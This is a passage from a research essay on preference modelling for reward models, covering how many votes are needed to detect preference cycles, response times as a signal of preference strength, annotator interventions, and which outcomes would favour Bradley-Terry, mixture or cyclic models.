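| 70% | 2.10 | 400 | 1,100 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 62 | 180 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 23 | 67 |

At 75%, testing 100 triads takes about 53,000 votes. That is expensive but feasible, since the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference made at least 120,000 individual judgments. If no model predicts the direction of the cycles, the researcher has to test both directions, which doubles the number of tests.

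If a model predicts the direction of each cycle, it can be tested with far fewer votes. Under a mixture of rankings, no triad has a true sum above 2, so the average over many triads cannot exceed 2. If the predicted cycles all have majorities of 75%, one vote per pair on each of about 62 triads would be enough to detect the excess in the average. This test would show that such cycles exist, but not which triads contain them. It could also miss real cycles if the model were right about only some of the triads. For example, if half the sums were 2.25 and half were 1.5, the average would be 1.88, which is below the limit.

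These calculations assume independent votes. If one person judges pairs from many prompts, the analysis should resample by person instead of by vote, and the study may need more participants.

### Response times

Annotation software could also record how long each choice takes, which can indicate how much the options differ. In Xing's analysis of the 31,854 judgments from the experiment with two bars and a target angle, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

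Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a drift-diffusion model to turn times into preference strengths. In this model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other, and a larger utility gap makes it build up faster. If z is +1 when a person chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, and t is the response time in suitable units, then

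utility gap = ½ × (average z) / (average t).

Response times help most when the choice is nearly certain. Gaps of 4 and 5 give choice rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, which are hard to tell apart, but the average response time is 18% shorter for the larger gap. Response times help much less when the choice is close. A gap of 0.5 gives a choice rate of 62%, and the average response time is only 2% shorter than for a tie.

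Sun and colleagues trained language-model architectures to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. They tested this on data from 42 people who chose between food gambles. For people unlike those in training, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of choices from 16 examples without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, it predicted 58.1% and 60.5%. In a simulation, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on new kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5% but lowered it on familiar kinds from 92.5% to 90.5%.

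They conclude that such adaptation is impossible from choices alone, but their proof covers a simplified network that can only apply a fixed linear rule to the average of a person's choices. If each person follows Bradley-Terry, as they assume, ordinary logistic regression would recover that person's weights from enough suitable comparisons. Using response times reduces the number of comparisons needed. The method could help to sort annotators into types and so test a mixture, but it gives each person one score per item and so cannot represent someone whose preferences cycle.

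Xing recommends using response times to separate responses that are equally good from responses whose difference is hard to see. The bars do not test this harder task, because the differences between them were visible. Response times measure how strongly people respond to what they notice. In a drift-diffusion model, an overlooked error adds nothing to the evidence, so a reader who misses it would be as slow and undecided as one who faces a true tie.

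*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) gives a condition on response times under which noisy choices reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise distribution. The method that identified cycles in choices between gambles builds on this idea. For text, the main difficulty is that response times include reading time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect, but Sun and colleagues warn that they may be hard to measure reliably. Comparing times for the same pair of responses would hold text length constant, but people would still read at different speeds.

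### Changing how annotators judge

If cycles arise because people overlook features, the cycles should disappear when people consider every feature. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning some annotators to rate both responses on every feature before choosing. For the original version of the worked triad, the salient-feature model predicts that these ratings would reduce the share who choose C over A from 86% to 40%. A mixture model predicts that any cycle would remain, with the three choice shares around it summing to no more than 2, because annotators would still disagree after rating every feature.

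*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) shows that interventions of this kind can change how people compare options. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short paths through it. The researchers tried to make them follow one of two preference models. "Partial return" adds up the points collected along a path, while "regret" measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. A path can collect more points but leave the vehicle in a worse position, so the two models sometimes predict different preferences.

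| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to use the model | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage preferences based on partial return, and asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third model instead moved people's preferences significantly towards the regret model. The researchers suspect that training people to use regret did not carry over to the new game because calculating it tired them out.

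Their results also show why agreement with a preference model is a poor measure of success on its own. Training people to use partial return made their choices fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse behaviour than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. The researchers could detect this because they had set the true rewards. With text, nobody knows the true reward, so teaching annotators to choose like a Bradley-Terry model could produce consistent data that misrepresent what people want.

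A checklist may also lead annotators to give weight to features they don't care about, so a cycle that vanished would be weak evidence that they had overlooked something. A better test would let people revise their original choice after completing the checklist and ask which answer they stand by. A separate group could also use the responses for a real task, such as fixing a leaking tap, and report which one worked better.

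### Which result would favour which model

Plain Bradley-Terry would be the best choice if the cycle sums on complete triads were no larger than sampling error allows, direct choices agreed with the rankings, and the richer models predicted new prompts no better. The cycle-sum result is meaningful only with enough votes. With 60 votes on each pair, a cycle sum has a standard error of about 0.45 at best, when votes on every pair are split almost evenly, so the researcher would have to combine many triads to detect small departures from zero.

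If the majorities never cycle, but the cycle sums are clearly nonzero or some triangle sums exceed 2, then one reward per response could still be right, but the fixed Bradley-Terry noise would need replacing. The natural candidate would be a model in which attention or difficulty depends on the pair.

Cycles with sums of 2 or less would favour a mixture if individuals give consistent answers when they repeat the triad, the rankings show the same majorities as the direct choices, and separate weights for each annotator improve predictions. Developers would then have to decide how to combine people's preferences, because changing the features would not settle that question.

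The case for a full-feature reward requires three results. The sums would have to exceed 2, the cycles would have to appear, reverse and vanish as the frozen selection rule predicts, and people who considered every feature would have to prefer the response with the higher full-feature utility. Without the last result, the reward model could overrule people's considered preferences.

A cyclic model would be the better choice if the same people repeat their cycles, keep them after careful review, and show new cycles that the model predicts on new prompts. The prompts need to be new because a general preference model with enough dimensions can fit any set of votes in its training data. If the model passes these tests, developers would have a reason to train for an equilibrium between responses instead of looking for a single best one.
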